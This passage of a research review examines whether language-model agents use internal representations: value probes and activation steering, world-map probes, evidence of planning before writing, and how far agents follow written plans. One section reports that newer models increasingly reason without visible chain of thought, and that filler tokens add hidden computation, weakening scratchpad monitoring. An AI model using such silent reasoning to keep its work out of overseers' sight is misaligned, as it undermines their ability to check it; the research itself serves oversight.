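In at least a third of these decisions, the agent chose a worse action even though its activations contained enough information to identify the better one. Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation. They emphasize that the reverse, where the agent was right and the probe was wrong, was rare. We learn little from this in the grid, because the probe was right at least 97% of the time.

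In WebShop, the probe was right more often when the agent chose badly than when it chose well. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was right in 86% of cases where the agent chose badly and 83% of those where it chose well. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 89% and 77%. If the agents based their choices on the information the probe reads, we'd expect the opposite. The agents picked the better of two products only about half the time, little better than chance. However, Luo and colleagues selected decisions where repeated sampling from the model had produced different choices, so these were probably harder than most.

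Saying that the network "represents" action values may also overstate the probe's result. The probe learned from hundreds of examples labelled with the right answer, which the network didn't have. The network's activations may contain all the information needed to rank the actions, even if no later layer combines it the way the probe does.

### Two ways to steer a choice

If the network doesn't use this information, an experimenter might be able to make it do so. Luo and colleagues first tried changing the activations along the direction that the probe reads. In the grid, the smallest change that would make the probe output the desired values had little effect on the model's choices. Larger changes in the same direction worked at some layers, but not consistently.

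They got better results by starting from differences that occur naturally. For the grid, they made pairs of prompts in which one cell was either open or blocked and recorded how the activations differed. Call this difference $\Delta h$ and the accompanying change in the values that the probe reads $\Delta v$. They then fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts one from the other:

$$B = \arg\min_{B} \sum_i w_i \,\|\Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i\|^2 + \lambda \|B\|^2$$

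The weights $w_i$ balance the comparisons, and the last term keeps the entries of $B$ small. To make an action look better by $\delta v$, they added $B\,\delta v$ to the activations. In WebShop, they fitted $B$ to the differences between pairs of products instead. They call the method Natural Value Transport.

A probe needs only a pattern that correlates with value, so editing that pattern may have no effect. Natural Value Transport reproduces the whole average change in the activations, including any part that later layers respond to. It shifted the models' preferences more consistently than editing the probe's pattern did, mostly in later layers. Neither random vectors of the same size nor a version with scrambled data matched its effect.

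Finally, they used the value probe to choose which action to favour at each step and Natural Value Transport to push the network towards it. In WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452, GPT-OSS-20B's from 0.417 to 0.458 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.473 to 0.501. In the grid, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, and the other two models improved by 6 and 9 percentage points. With only 100 test maps, the smaller gains amount to a handful of episodes. Some of the improvement may also come from software outside the network, which replaced any move into a known obstacle with the valid move that the probe ranked highest.

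These gains show that the probe's ranking is useful and that the edits can change decisions, but not that the network normally uses the same values to choose. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a blocked cell changes more than the value of a move, so the edit may also carry information such as "there is a wall above". The improved agent also includes the experimenters' probe, which selects the action to favour and was not part of the original agent.

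### The map was already in the prompt

The grid agents in both studies had little need for a map of their own. Arghal and colleagues printed the complete grid in every prompt. Luo and colleagues hid most of it from the agent at the start, but their harness kept a list of every cell discovered and put the updated list into each prompt. In one example, an agent moves up from [1,0] and finds that [1,2] is blocked, and the next prompt lists [1,2] as an obstacle. Luo and colleagues also instructed the model not to reconstruct the map from the dialogue.

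Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to label all 25 cells as free, blocked or unknown. The probe labelled every cell correctly in 72% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. This shows, unsurprisingly, that the network had taken in the list, but the agent's map is kept in the harness between moves.

The same difficulty came up with the coding agent whose transcript contained its test results, and it also affects earlier work. In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) probed models in a 5-by-5 grid and gave them the current state at every step, as coordinates, a drawn map or a description in words.

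Arghal and colleagues had good reasons to print the map. They wanted to study pursuit of a goal without also testing memory. When they covered most of the grid in fog and gave the model the full history instead, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model in late 2025, also backtracked unnecessarily. But printing the map removed the situation in which an agent most needs an internal map.

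The values of moves are stronger evidence than the maps, because no prompt in these studies contained those values. Working out that a detour makes one move better than another requires combining the obstacles, the agent's position and the goal. A linear probe can't do much of that, so the network probably did most of it. The network may have done so afresh in each call from the list in the prompt, without keeping anything from one move to the next.

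One could separate copying from tracking by removing the list and leaving only a log of the agent's moves and what it found after each one. The network would then have to add up the moves to work out where the agent is and which cells are blocked. An equally simple probe trained on the text of the log would show how much of this information is recoverable without the network.

In a variant of this experiment, the harness could leave the list in the prompt with one entry out of date, so that the list shows [1,2] as free while the log implies that it is blocked. If the probe's output is "free", it has probably found a copy of the list, but if the output is "blocked", it has found something the network computed from the log. The experimenter would still have to edit that cell in the activations, without changing the text, and see whether the agent takes a detour.

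### When the state has to be inferred

Nobody has yet run this exact experiment on these agents, but researchers have hidden the state from the model in simpler tasks. An early example is Othello-GPT, which received only a list of moves.

General language models may not keep a running record in the same way. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) described seven boxes and their contents to models, gave instructions such as moving the apple from Box 0 to Box 1, and then asked what one box contained. At the last token, their probes predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in that box. Probes for the location of every object were less than 30% accurate for the objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts once the question is clear,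 instead of updating a record of all the boxes as they read.

If agents work like this, a probe that finds an accurate map just before an action may be detecting one the network had just built for that decision, and the lasting record would be the text. The main results come from CodeLlama-13B, an older model that completed the sentence without writing any reasoning, so an agent that reasons in a scratchpad may behave differently.

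Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested agents that had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally, a background job toggled a file's lock and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. Whether a file was locked always followed from the history. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the lock rule, compared with about 2% when it reasoned first.

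The state was measured by asking the model directly whether a file was locked and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. Without reasoning, these answers became less reliable after a switch, and Qwen3-8B tended to give the old state. Printing an accurate table of all the locks did not reproduce the benefit of the model's own reasoning, so a network can fail to use a map even when it is in the prompt.

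Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, compared a map given in the prompt with one that models had to infer. They assigned an arbitrary word to each cell of a grid and showed models only the words visited on a long random walk. The models' activations came to reflect the layout, with the words for neighbouring cells closer together. The models then saw pairs of words that were, for example, two cells apart in the same direction, and had to complete a new pair. Open models got roughly 40% right on a 4 by 4 grid. When the prompt gave the coordinates of each word, some got more than 75%. Lepori and colleagues describe the inferred map as largely "inert", meaning it is present in the activations but has little effect on the answers.

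Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, repeated the task with up to 32 solved examples before the question. Each example assigned the words to different cells, so the model couldn't copy an answer. Accuracy rose with the examples, but probes recovered the map about equally well without them.

They then used amnesic probing to erase the map, retraining the probe and repeating the erasure 20 times in case copies of the map remained elsewhere. This did more damage than removing the same number of unrelated dimensions, and the difference was larger when the model had seen examples. So the examples made the model rely more on a map it already had. Matsutani and colleagues say this accounts for only part of the improvement, because the model also learns shortcuts from the examples, such as ruling out unlikely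 words.

The probe's score hardly changed, but how much the model used the map did change, so a finding that a network does not use its map may hold only for one way of writing the prompt.

Even a successful edit can be hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes experiments that change a model's estimate of a hidden state and then check its output. Because the estimate partly overlaps with the model's prediction of the next word, an edit might change the output directly without otherwise changing the estimate. The researchers tried to rule this out with edits that left the predicted word unchanged, and these still affected the model's later activations.

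### Planners trained on action sequences

An agent trained on a particular environment may develop better representations of it than a general model that reads a new map in its prompt. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, on plans for two standard problems, stacking blocks (Blocksworld) and delivering packages by plane (Logistics). Given a starting state and a goal, the model had to produce the whole sequence of actions. When trained on actions alone, it solved about 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on.

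Half of the trained versions were of this kind and were not given the states between actions. For example, if a plan begins by picking up block A, the model cannot pick up block B next because its hand is full. The prompt doesn't state this, so the model has to derive it from the starting state and the action.

Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random step, added every possible next action in turn, and trained linear probes to tell from the activations whether the action was valid. The probes were almost perfect from the middle layers upwards. Half of the models had learned to write out the full state after each action, but this made no significant difference to the probes' accuracy. The probes' success therefore can't be explained by the activations copying a printed state, which could explain the results of the grid studies.

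The probes did less well on the state itself. They were very accurate on whether the hand was empty, but poor at identifying which block was on which. Emami and colleagues call this partial recovery of a world model. The scores may also be uneven because some facts are true far less often than others, which gives a probe fewer positive examples to learn from.

The researchers also checked whether the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. The result depended heavily on the training plans. Models trained on random sequences of valid actions did so in about 81% of cases, those trained on random sequences that never returned to an earlier state in 29%, and those trained on efficient plans in only 9%. Yet the probes for valid actions worked well on all of these models.

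This resembles value-policy dissociation, but it isn't necessarily a failure. Training only on efficient plans teaches a model to give high probability to the next useful action. It doesn't teach the model to rank a pointless but permitted action above an impossible one, and the model can plan almost perfectly without doing so. Luo and colleagues' agents, by contrast, did worse at their tasks because they chose the wrong actions.

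The gap between the probes' accuracy and the models' success at reaching goals widened on larger problems. With six to ten blocks instead of three to five, the models trained on ordinary random sequences reached none of their goals. Those trained on efficient plans still solved 59% of the problems with six blocks and 6% of those with ten. The probes for valid actions still scored well in every case. A model that recognizes valid actions must still find a sequence of them that reaches the goal.

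Emami and colleagues did not edit the activations, so they can't tell whether the models use this information when they plan. Each probe also read the activations at the words of the proposed action, after the model had processed those words, so the results show that the network can evaluate an action it has been given, but not that it had considered the action beforehand.

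## How far a model plans before it writes anything

To find out whether a network has already considered an action when it starts to write, researchers have to examine its activations before the action appears in the text. If the network can work out a long task without writing, an agent's scratchpad is mostly a report of a plan already made; otherwise, much of the planning happens in the scratchpad, and removing the text would remove part of the plan.

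### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence that a model plans before it writes comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. In one experiment, the model had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line described a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. A network that produces one token at a time could ignore the rhyme until the last word and then pick a word that fits, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads up to it.

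Their method, circuit tracing, replaces parts of the network with a more readable substitute that breaks the activations down into features. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as a particular word. The researchers can then trace which features influence which others, and check the results by suppressing some of the features.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Without intervention, the model ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, so the model had been using the planned ending to choose them, not just encoding it.

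The planned word was about six tokens away, the length of a short line of verse. That is impressive for a network trained to predict the next token, but the plan in the date-parser example covers an edit, a data update and a test run, which might take hundreds of tokens and several tool calls. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the Haiku result as qualitative and proposes much simpler measures, which it applies to rhymes and question answering.

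### Planning or improvising

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned the rabbit experiment into a general method for detecting planning in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations using a few active features out of thousands. Each feature $f$ has a direction $d_f$ in activation space. Suppose the network is about to write token $y_n$ and will later write token $y_m$. They count the network as planning for $y_m$ if some feature at an earlier position $t$ passes two tests.

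- Future-token encoding: when the researchers pass $d_f$ through the network's output layer, $y_m$ is among the tokens it favours most.
- Precursor influence: when they replace the activations $h_t$ with $h_t - \alpha d_f$, for some positive number $\alpha$, and let the network continue, the next token changes, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes, and $y_m$ disappears.

If suppressing the feature affects $y_m$ only at the position just before it, Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation.

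They applied the tests to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. Its 26 layers, with roughly 16,000 features each, give about 42 million combinations of feature and position in a text of 100 tokens. So they started with the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that best explained the next token, and suppressed related features in groups.

Given the carrot line, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features passed both tests. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Other features there responded to sounds such as "et" and to phrases such as "had to grab". Gemma seems to have found the rhyme only at the last word, so a rhyme alone is not evidence of a plan.

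They then took 60 short Python tasks that the model could solve. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. They could not classify the other 36, in some cases because the later token already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing the features produced nonsense. The model planned in 22% of all the tasks, or 54% of those they could classify.

In one task, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number, and its solution began by sorting the digits. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote the name of the list. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model started a different program that never sorted anything and failed the tests. This is convincing evidence that the model planned ahead, though only by a token or two.

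Another case is hard to accept. The task was to find the $n$-th tetrahedral number, whose formula contains the factor $(n+2)$. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan to write "2" back to a feature at the word "find", the 18th token of the prompt. At that point the network has read that it should write a function to find something, but not what, so nothing at "find" can be a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature changed the answer, but probably because a large change early in the prompt affected everything after it.

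The count of 13 may therefore be too high. It could also be too low, because the first test detects only plans to write a particular token. An intention such as "solve this recursively" might not favour any one token enough to pass.

Nainani and colleagues also tested the base model, which is Gemma before it was trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign feature, it wrote the right one. They conclude that instruction training refines planning that already exists. But the planned tasks may simply have been harder, and the base model was bound to look worse on tasks chosen because the instruction-trained version could solve them.

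### What a paragraph break reveals

An agent's plan is more likely to be about a topic or a stage of work than a single word. *PARASCOPES* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) looked for information about whole paragraphs in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the break between two paragraphs and tried two ways of reconstructing the next paragraph from them.

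The simpler way, which needs no training, is to copy the activations into a second run of the same model, whose context is otherwise blank, and let the model write. The other way uses a linear map, trained on a large set of the model's own texts, to convert the activations into a numerical summary of the coming paragraph. A separate decoder then turns the summary into words.

For comparison, the model also received only the first few tokens of the real paragraph, with no other context. On a measure of similarity to the real paragraph, the copied activations scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the first five tokens and 0.20 for no information. When the model had the full preceding text and wrote the paragraph again, it scored 0.82. So the activations revealed roughly as much about the paragraph as its first five tokens would. That doesn't mean the model had planned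 exactly five tokens ahead, because the comparison measures only the amount of information.

Topics were much easier to recover than details. The linear map produced text on at least a related topic 76% of the time, but matched the original's details in moderate depth only 3% of the time. By the same measures, copied activations scored 43% on topic and 15% on detail. Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the entire text from the activations at the end of the request, but got the general subject right only about half the time and recovered very little else.

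They define planning generously, as anything they can decode before the model writes it. The requests usually specified what to write about, so the network may have taken the topic from its prompt, as with the grid maps. The blank-context baseline doesn't control for this because it wasn't given the request.

Their evidence on timing is more informative. They had Gemma-2-9B write about pairs of unrelated topics, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture, and copied its activations from positions around the break. Across 20 pairs, similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to retrieve the next topic when it needs it, much as the models in the box experiments gathered the relevant facts only once they had a question. If agents do the same with the stages of a task, a probe in the middle of one stage could find no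 sign of the next, even though the agent later carries it out.

### One step ahead of the scratchpad

A transformer's structure suggests a limit on how far it can plan without writing. It passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and a result computed in one layer is available to later tokens only in the layers above. A calculation whose steps each depend on the one before can therefore run out of layers. If the model writes an intermediate result as text, that result enters again at the bottom of the stack and the calculation can continue.

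Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested how much of a calculation is present in the activations before the network writes it. Their probe, called Tele-Lens, takes the activations $h$ at one token and one layer and computes

$$\tilde h = \mathrm{GeLU}\big((h + e_\delta)A\big)B, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde h L)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices that compress the activations to 256 numbers and expand them again, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and $L$ is the network's own output layer, which stays fixed during training. The result $p$ gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The learned vector $e_\delta$ specifies how many tokens ahead to predict, up to eight. They trained similar probes to predict the final answer and the total length of the reasoning.

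They used two models and 12 tasks, which ranged from general knowledge to competition mathematics. One model was Qwen3-32B, an open model that reasons in writing. The other was a seven-billion-parameter model that they trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning, and its reasoning was much shorter.

The clearest result comes from Parity, a task in which the model must decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models count through the sequence in writing. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is no better than guessing. After the last digit, it gave 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. Just before the final step, the running count was in the scratchpad and the remaining digit was in the prompt, so the model was one step from the answer. The probe found no sign that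 the network had taken that step in advance.

In this task the models clearly work out the answer in the scratchpad. When they had to answer without writing any reasoning, their accuracy was close to chance. The same was true of Cycle, where the model has to decide from a list of links whether two points are connected.

Questions about common sense and general knowledge were an exception, as the probe could often predict the final answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. But these predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when asked to respond immediately, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough first impression rather than the result of a silent chain of reasoning.

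The impression is still useful. Xu and colleagues measured how settled it was by the normalized entropy

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each of the 20 possible answer tokens. It is 0 if the probe is certain and 1 if it considers all the answers equally likely. They let Qwen3-32B skip its written reasoning whenever this value fell below 0.1 within the first five tokens. The model skipped it for 16.2% of common-sense questions and for no Parity problems, and average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. Across the 12 tasks, though, it skipped just 2.8% of its reasoning, so for most problems there was no confident early answer.

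Xu and colleagues also report that the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens, except in tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. This is weaker evidence of a short horizon than the Parity result, because a person can know what point they are about to make without knowing what their eighth word will be.

The length of the reasoning is a better measure, since it doesn't depend on wording. Early activations predicted this length well for Parity and for a task about sums of numbers, but in both tasks it grows with the length of the problem, which is available from the input. In Cycle, it depends on the path between the two points, and early activations predicted it poorly. The results were similar for the grid-world agents, whose activations before reasoning seldom revealed a sequence of five correct moves.

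Xu and colleagues treat the model they trained as an "upper bound" on silent planning in these tasks. That bound can only apply to networks of about the same size and design, and the leading models of late 2026 are very different.

### What newer models do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, has been tracking how much models can do without visible reasoning. Its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the researchers' figures for mathematics in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Previously tested models had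 managed only problems that take those students up to about six minutes.

These times describe how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model spent on them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) applies the same kind of measure to a wider range of tasks ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for visible reasoning). The model had to begin its reply with the final answer and used no hidden reasoning tokens. The table compares some of its percentage scores with those of the earlier GPT-5.5.

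| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following chains of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Harder visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen (number grids) | 3 | 15 |

The look-up task most resembles the tasks Xu and colleagues used. Each look-up depends on the result of the previous one, and Astra followed chains of ten without an error. The smaller models in the Parity experiment showed no sign of working even one digit ahead. But Astra's silent reasoning has not improved evenly. It still did badly at sudoku and KenKen, where a solver usually has to try possibilities and keep track of many cells.

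The post summarizes such scores as a time horizon, the length of task (in human time) at which the model succeeds half the time. Astra's horizon is hard to estimate because it got at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks. A curve fitted to the short-answer tasks puts the horizon at 2.5 hours, which the researchers don't trust. They therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting between two and 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This gives the curve

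$$P(\text{success}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + (t/18.7)^{0.55}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length in minutes. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes, with anything from eight minutes to an hour possible. GPT-5.5's horizon was three minutes.

One commenter questioned the assumption that Astra would fail all of the imaginary tasks. The estimate does depend on that assumption, and the middle estimate ranges from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours with different numbers and lengths of imaginary tasks. The curve also falls slowly, so the task length at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time is only about a minute and a half. An increase from GPT-5.5 is still hard to doubt, because the raw scores in the table don't depend on imaginary tasks.

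Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for causes in OpenAI's own models. They found that reasoning without written steps improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and also with some changes in architecture. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity, whose logarithm is

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

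for a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_N$. Lower values mean better predictions. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, this figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged geometrically, has risen from about 37% to more than 45%.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together. If this continues, silent reasoning will grow as a by-product of ordinary progress in training, without any developer aiming for it.

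The change in architecture affects the limit on layers more directly. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run some layers several times before producing a token. This allows a longer chain of dependent steps between written tokens. It isn't clear how much of Astra's improvement comes from looping. Several safety experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about the technique's effect on Astra than about other companies copying it and taking it further.

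An agent's text can also help it reason without containing any of the reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each mathematics problem raised Astra's score by about 12 percentage points. The numbers were unrelated to the problems, but they gave the network more positions at which to compute before answering. Some of the benefit of a long scratchpad could also come from these extra positions, and a person reading it wouldn't be able to tell.

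None of this shows that Astra can plan a 40-minute agent job without writing anything down. A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it and has one short answer, but the agent in the date-parser example could not know which test would fail until it ran the tests. The studies also measured answers without examining activations, so they show that the network can do more computation between tokens, but not that it holds a sequence of future actions.

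A model like Astra could well have a plan as short as the one in that example complete before it writes a word. It is much less likely to have planned all of a fifty-step repair by then, since most of the later steps depend on results that the agent hasn't seen yet.

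## Whether written plans control what agents do

An agent can't work out most of a long repair in advance, so it usually has a written plan, which it either wrote itself or received with its instructions. Anyone who reads the transcript can see this plan, but the agent may not be acting on it. It might take the plan's steps out of habit, or write a plan and then respond to whatever comes up.

### Scoring how well an agent follows a plan

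Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *From Plan to Action*, using 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: navigation (find and read the relevant code), reproduction (write a test that shows the bug), patching (edit the code) and validation (test the edit). They ran it with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a coding model with 24 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were 497 real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

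A program labelled each action with its phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two researchers on a sample of 320 actions. Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan and $S$ the set of phases that appear in a trajectory. Compliance has three parts:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{order} = \frac{L}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|}$$

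Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is based on $L$, the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that weren't in the plan. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, $(\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$.

In one trajectory, the agent wrote and ran tests in steps 1 to 4, began reading the code at step 5, edited it at step 8 and validated the edit at step 10. The first appearances of navigation, reproduction, patching and validation are therefore 5, 1, 8 and 10. Three of these (1, 8 and 10) are in increasing order, so order is 3/4. Coverage and fidelity are both 1, which gives

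$$(1 \times 0.75 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.91$$

The agent failed to fix the bug. An agent can also skip half the plan and still score fairly high. One that only reads some code, edits it and submits the result scores $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$.

### Workflows learned in training

Devstral followed the standard plan most consistently, carrying out the phases in order but adding some of its own. When Liu and colleagues deleted the whole plan from the instructions, it still mostly went through the same four phases. It had presumably learned this workflow in training, so its high compliance is weak evidence that it was using the written plan.

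Without a plan, GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug, and the two DeepSeek models tended to read some code, patch it and stop. All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. Devstral and GPT-5 mini fixed only slightly fewer, but DeepSeek-R1 fixed far fewer, even though it had followed the plan least when given one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can guide a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't carry out the plan's phases. If so, judging a written plan's influence by compliance can underestimate it as well as overestimate it.

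Compliance also depends on task difficulty. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when it was easy and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. Its failed runs were slightly more compliant than its successful ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. For Devstral and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs were significantly more compliant than failed ones.

The agent fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. Chance explains many of these cases, but Liu and colleagues found a pattern in the rest. When the agent followed the standard plan, it wrote a faulty test for the bug and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The written plan seems to have affected the agent's actions here, for the worse, though the model may also have seen the correct patch in its training data.

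### Changing the plan

They also tried six other versions of the plan.

| Change to the standard plan | Effect on bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Remove reproduction | Fell for all four models |
| Remove validation | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, only slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Add runs of the project's existing tests at the start and end | Fell slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral, more for DeepSeek-V3 |
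| Add a summary of changes at the end | Almost no effect, except on DeepSeek-R1 |
| Put patching before reproduction | Fell somewhat for GPT-5 mini and Devstral, almost unchanged for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeat the standard plan every five steps | Rose for all four models |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. The clearest evidence comes from plans that left out the reproduction phase. With these plans, Devstral and GPT-5 mini wrote tests for the bug less consistently than with no plan, and they fixed noticeably fewer bugs. The incomplete plan seems to have partly suppressed a useful habit, which could happen only if the models were using the plan. The conclusion doesn't hold equally for every model and phase, since DeepSeek-V3 performed only slightly worse when the plan left out validation.

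The reordered plan had less control over Devstral, which kept reproducing bugs before patching them. Its order score was about 0.75, the score an agent gets by following the original order when the plan swaps the two middle phases. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, as the new plan instructed, but it tended to do that without a plan too.

DeepSeek-V3 fixed 196 bugs with the reordered plan and 191 with the standard one, a difference well within the variation between runs. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, DeepSeek-V3 got the same result all three times on only 323 of the 497 bugs, and Devstral on only 308. On the bugs where DeepSeek-V3's results were stable, the small advantage of the reordered plan disappeared.

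The benefit of the reminders is harder to dismiss, because they also helped on the stable bugs. All four models fixed more bugs with reminders, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three. Reminders may therefore help in some way other than making agents follow the phases, such as by bringing them back to the bug after they wander into unrelated folders.

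They also repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks are less likely to be in the training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average, so some of the compliance on the first benchmark may have come from familiarity with its tasks. But the comparison uses only 31 tasks, which they chose because at least one of the models could solve them with the standard plan. The agents also spent much of their effort on repeated reading and patching, so many may not have reached validation.

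### DeepSeek-R1's broken tool calls

DeepSeek-R1 seemed to depend on the plan although it ignored much of it. Many of its runs, however, failed because of formatting errors. With reproduction removed from the plan, it wrote its tool requests as plain text instead of in the required format on 349 tasks, and the harness ended the runs after repeated errors. The same thing happened on 413 tasks with the added summary. A summary at the end shouldn't change how an agent looks for a bug, so poor planning is an unlikely explanation for these failures.

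The compliance scores also show signs of these breakdowns. With validation removed, DeepSeek-R1's failed runs covered only 20% of the three remaining phases on average, or 0.6 of a phase per run, so at least about 40% of those runs must have ended before the agent did anything that counted as part of the plan. A run that breaks down early has low compliance and leaves the bug unfixed, so these runs alone would make compliance correlate with success, even if following the plan had no benefit.

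Liu and colleagues don't report how often DeepSeek-R1 made these errors without a plan. Broken tool calls may also have caused some of its performance loss in that setting, so its result is weak evidence that a model can depend on a plan without following it. The results for the other three models don't have this problem.

### Removing a plan and switching it

Even with working tools, removing a plan is a poor test of whether an agent uses it, because the agent's behavior stays the same if the plan recommends what it would do anyway. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) measured how misleading this test can be.

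They used 160 tasks, mostly in customer service, in which an agent had two useful things to look up and could do so in either order. One plan put A first, and a matching plan put B first. For GPT-5.6 Luna on the retail tasks, the agent looked up A first 90.9% of the time with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. The effect of switching plans is the effect of removing the A-first plan plus the difference between having no plan and having the B-first plan:

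$$90.6 \approx 6.0 + 84.6$$

Across two models and three sets of tasks, switching plans changed the agent's choice by 67 to 99 percentage points, while removing the A-first plan changed it by 6 to 24. In the case where removal had a 6-point effect, a researcher who ran only that test might have concluded that the agent barely used the plan.

The agent's preference for A depended mostly on how the harness displayed the records. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the list of a customer's orders. Without a plan, Luna chose A in 96.7% of runs with the original list and in none with the reversed list. When Luna had a plan, the plan completely controlled its choice with either list.

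Devstral's small loss without a plan is therefore weak evidence that it ignores plans, because the standard plan matched its habits. The reordered plan was a better test, and there Devstral kept to its own order. Luna may have behaved differently because it had little reason to prefer one record over the other, whereas Devstral had a learned workflow that worked better than the new plan. This is only a guess, since the models also differ.

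Li and colleagues measured only which record the agent looked up first. In retail and airline tasks, a single sentence stating the priority worked about as well as a full plan. Their result therefore shows that text can control a choice, but it doesn't show that agents carry out long plans. When they let the agents finish their tasks, having a plan made no clear difference to success in these two settings.

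### Plans that agents write for themselves

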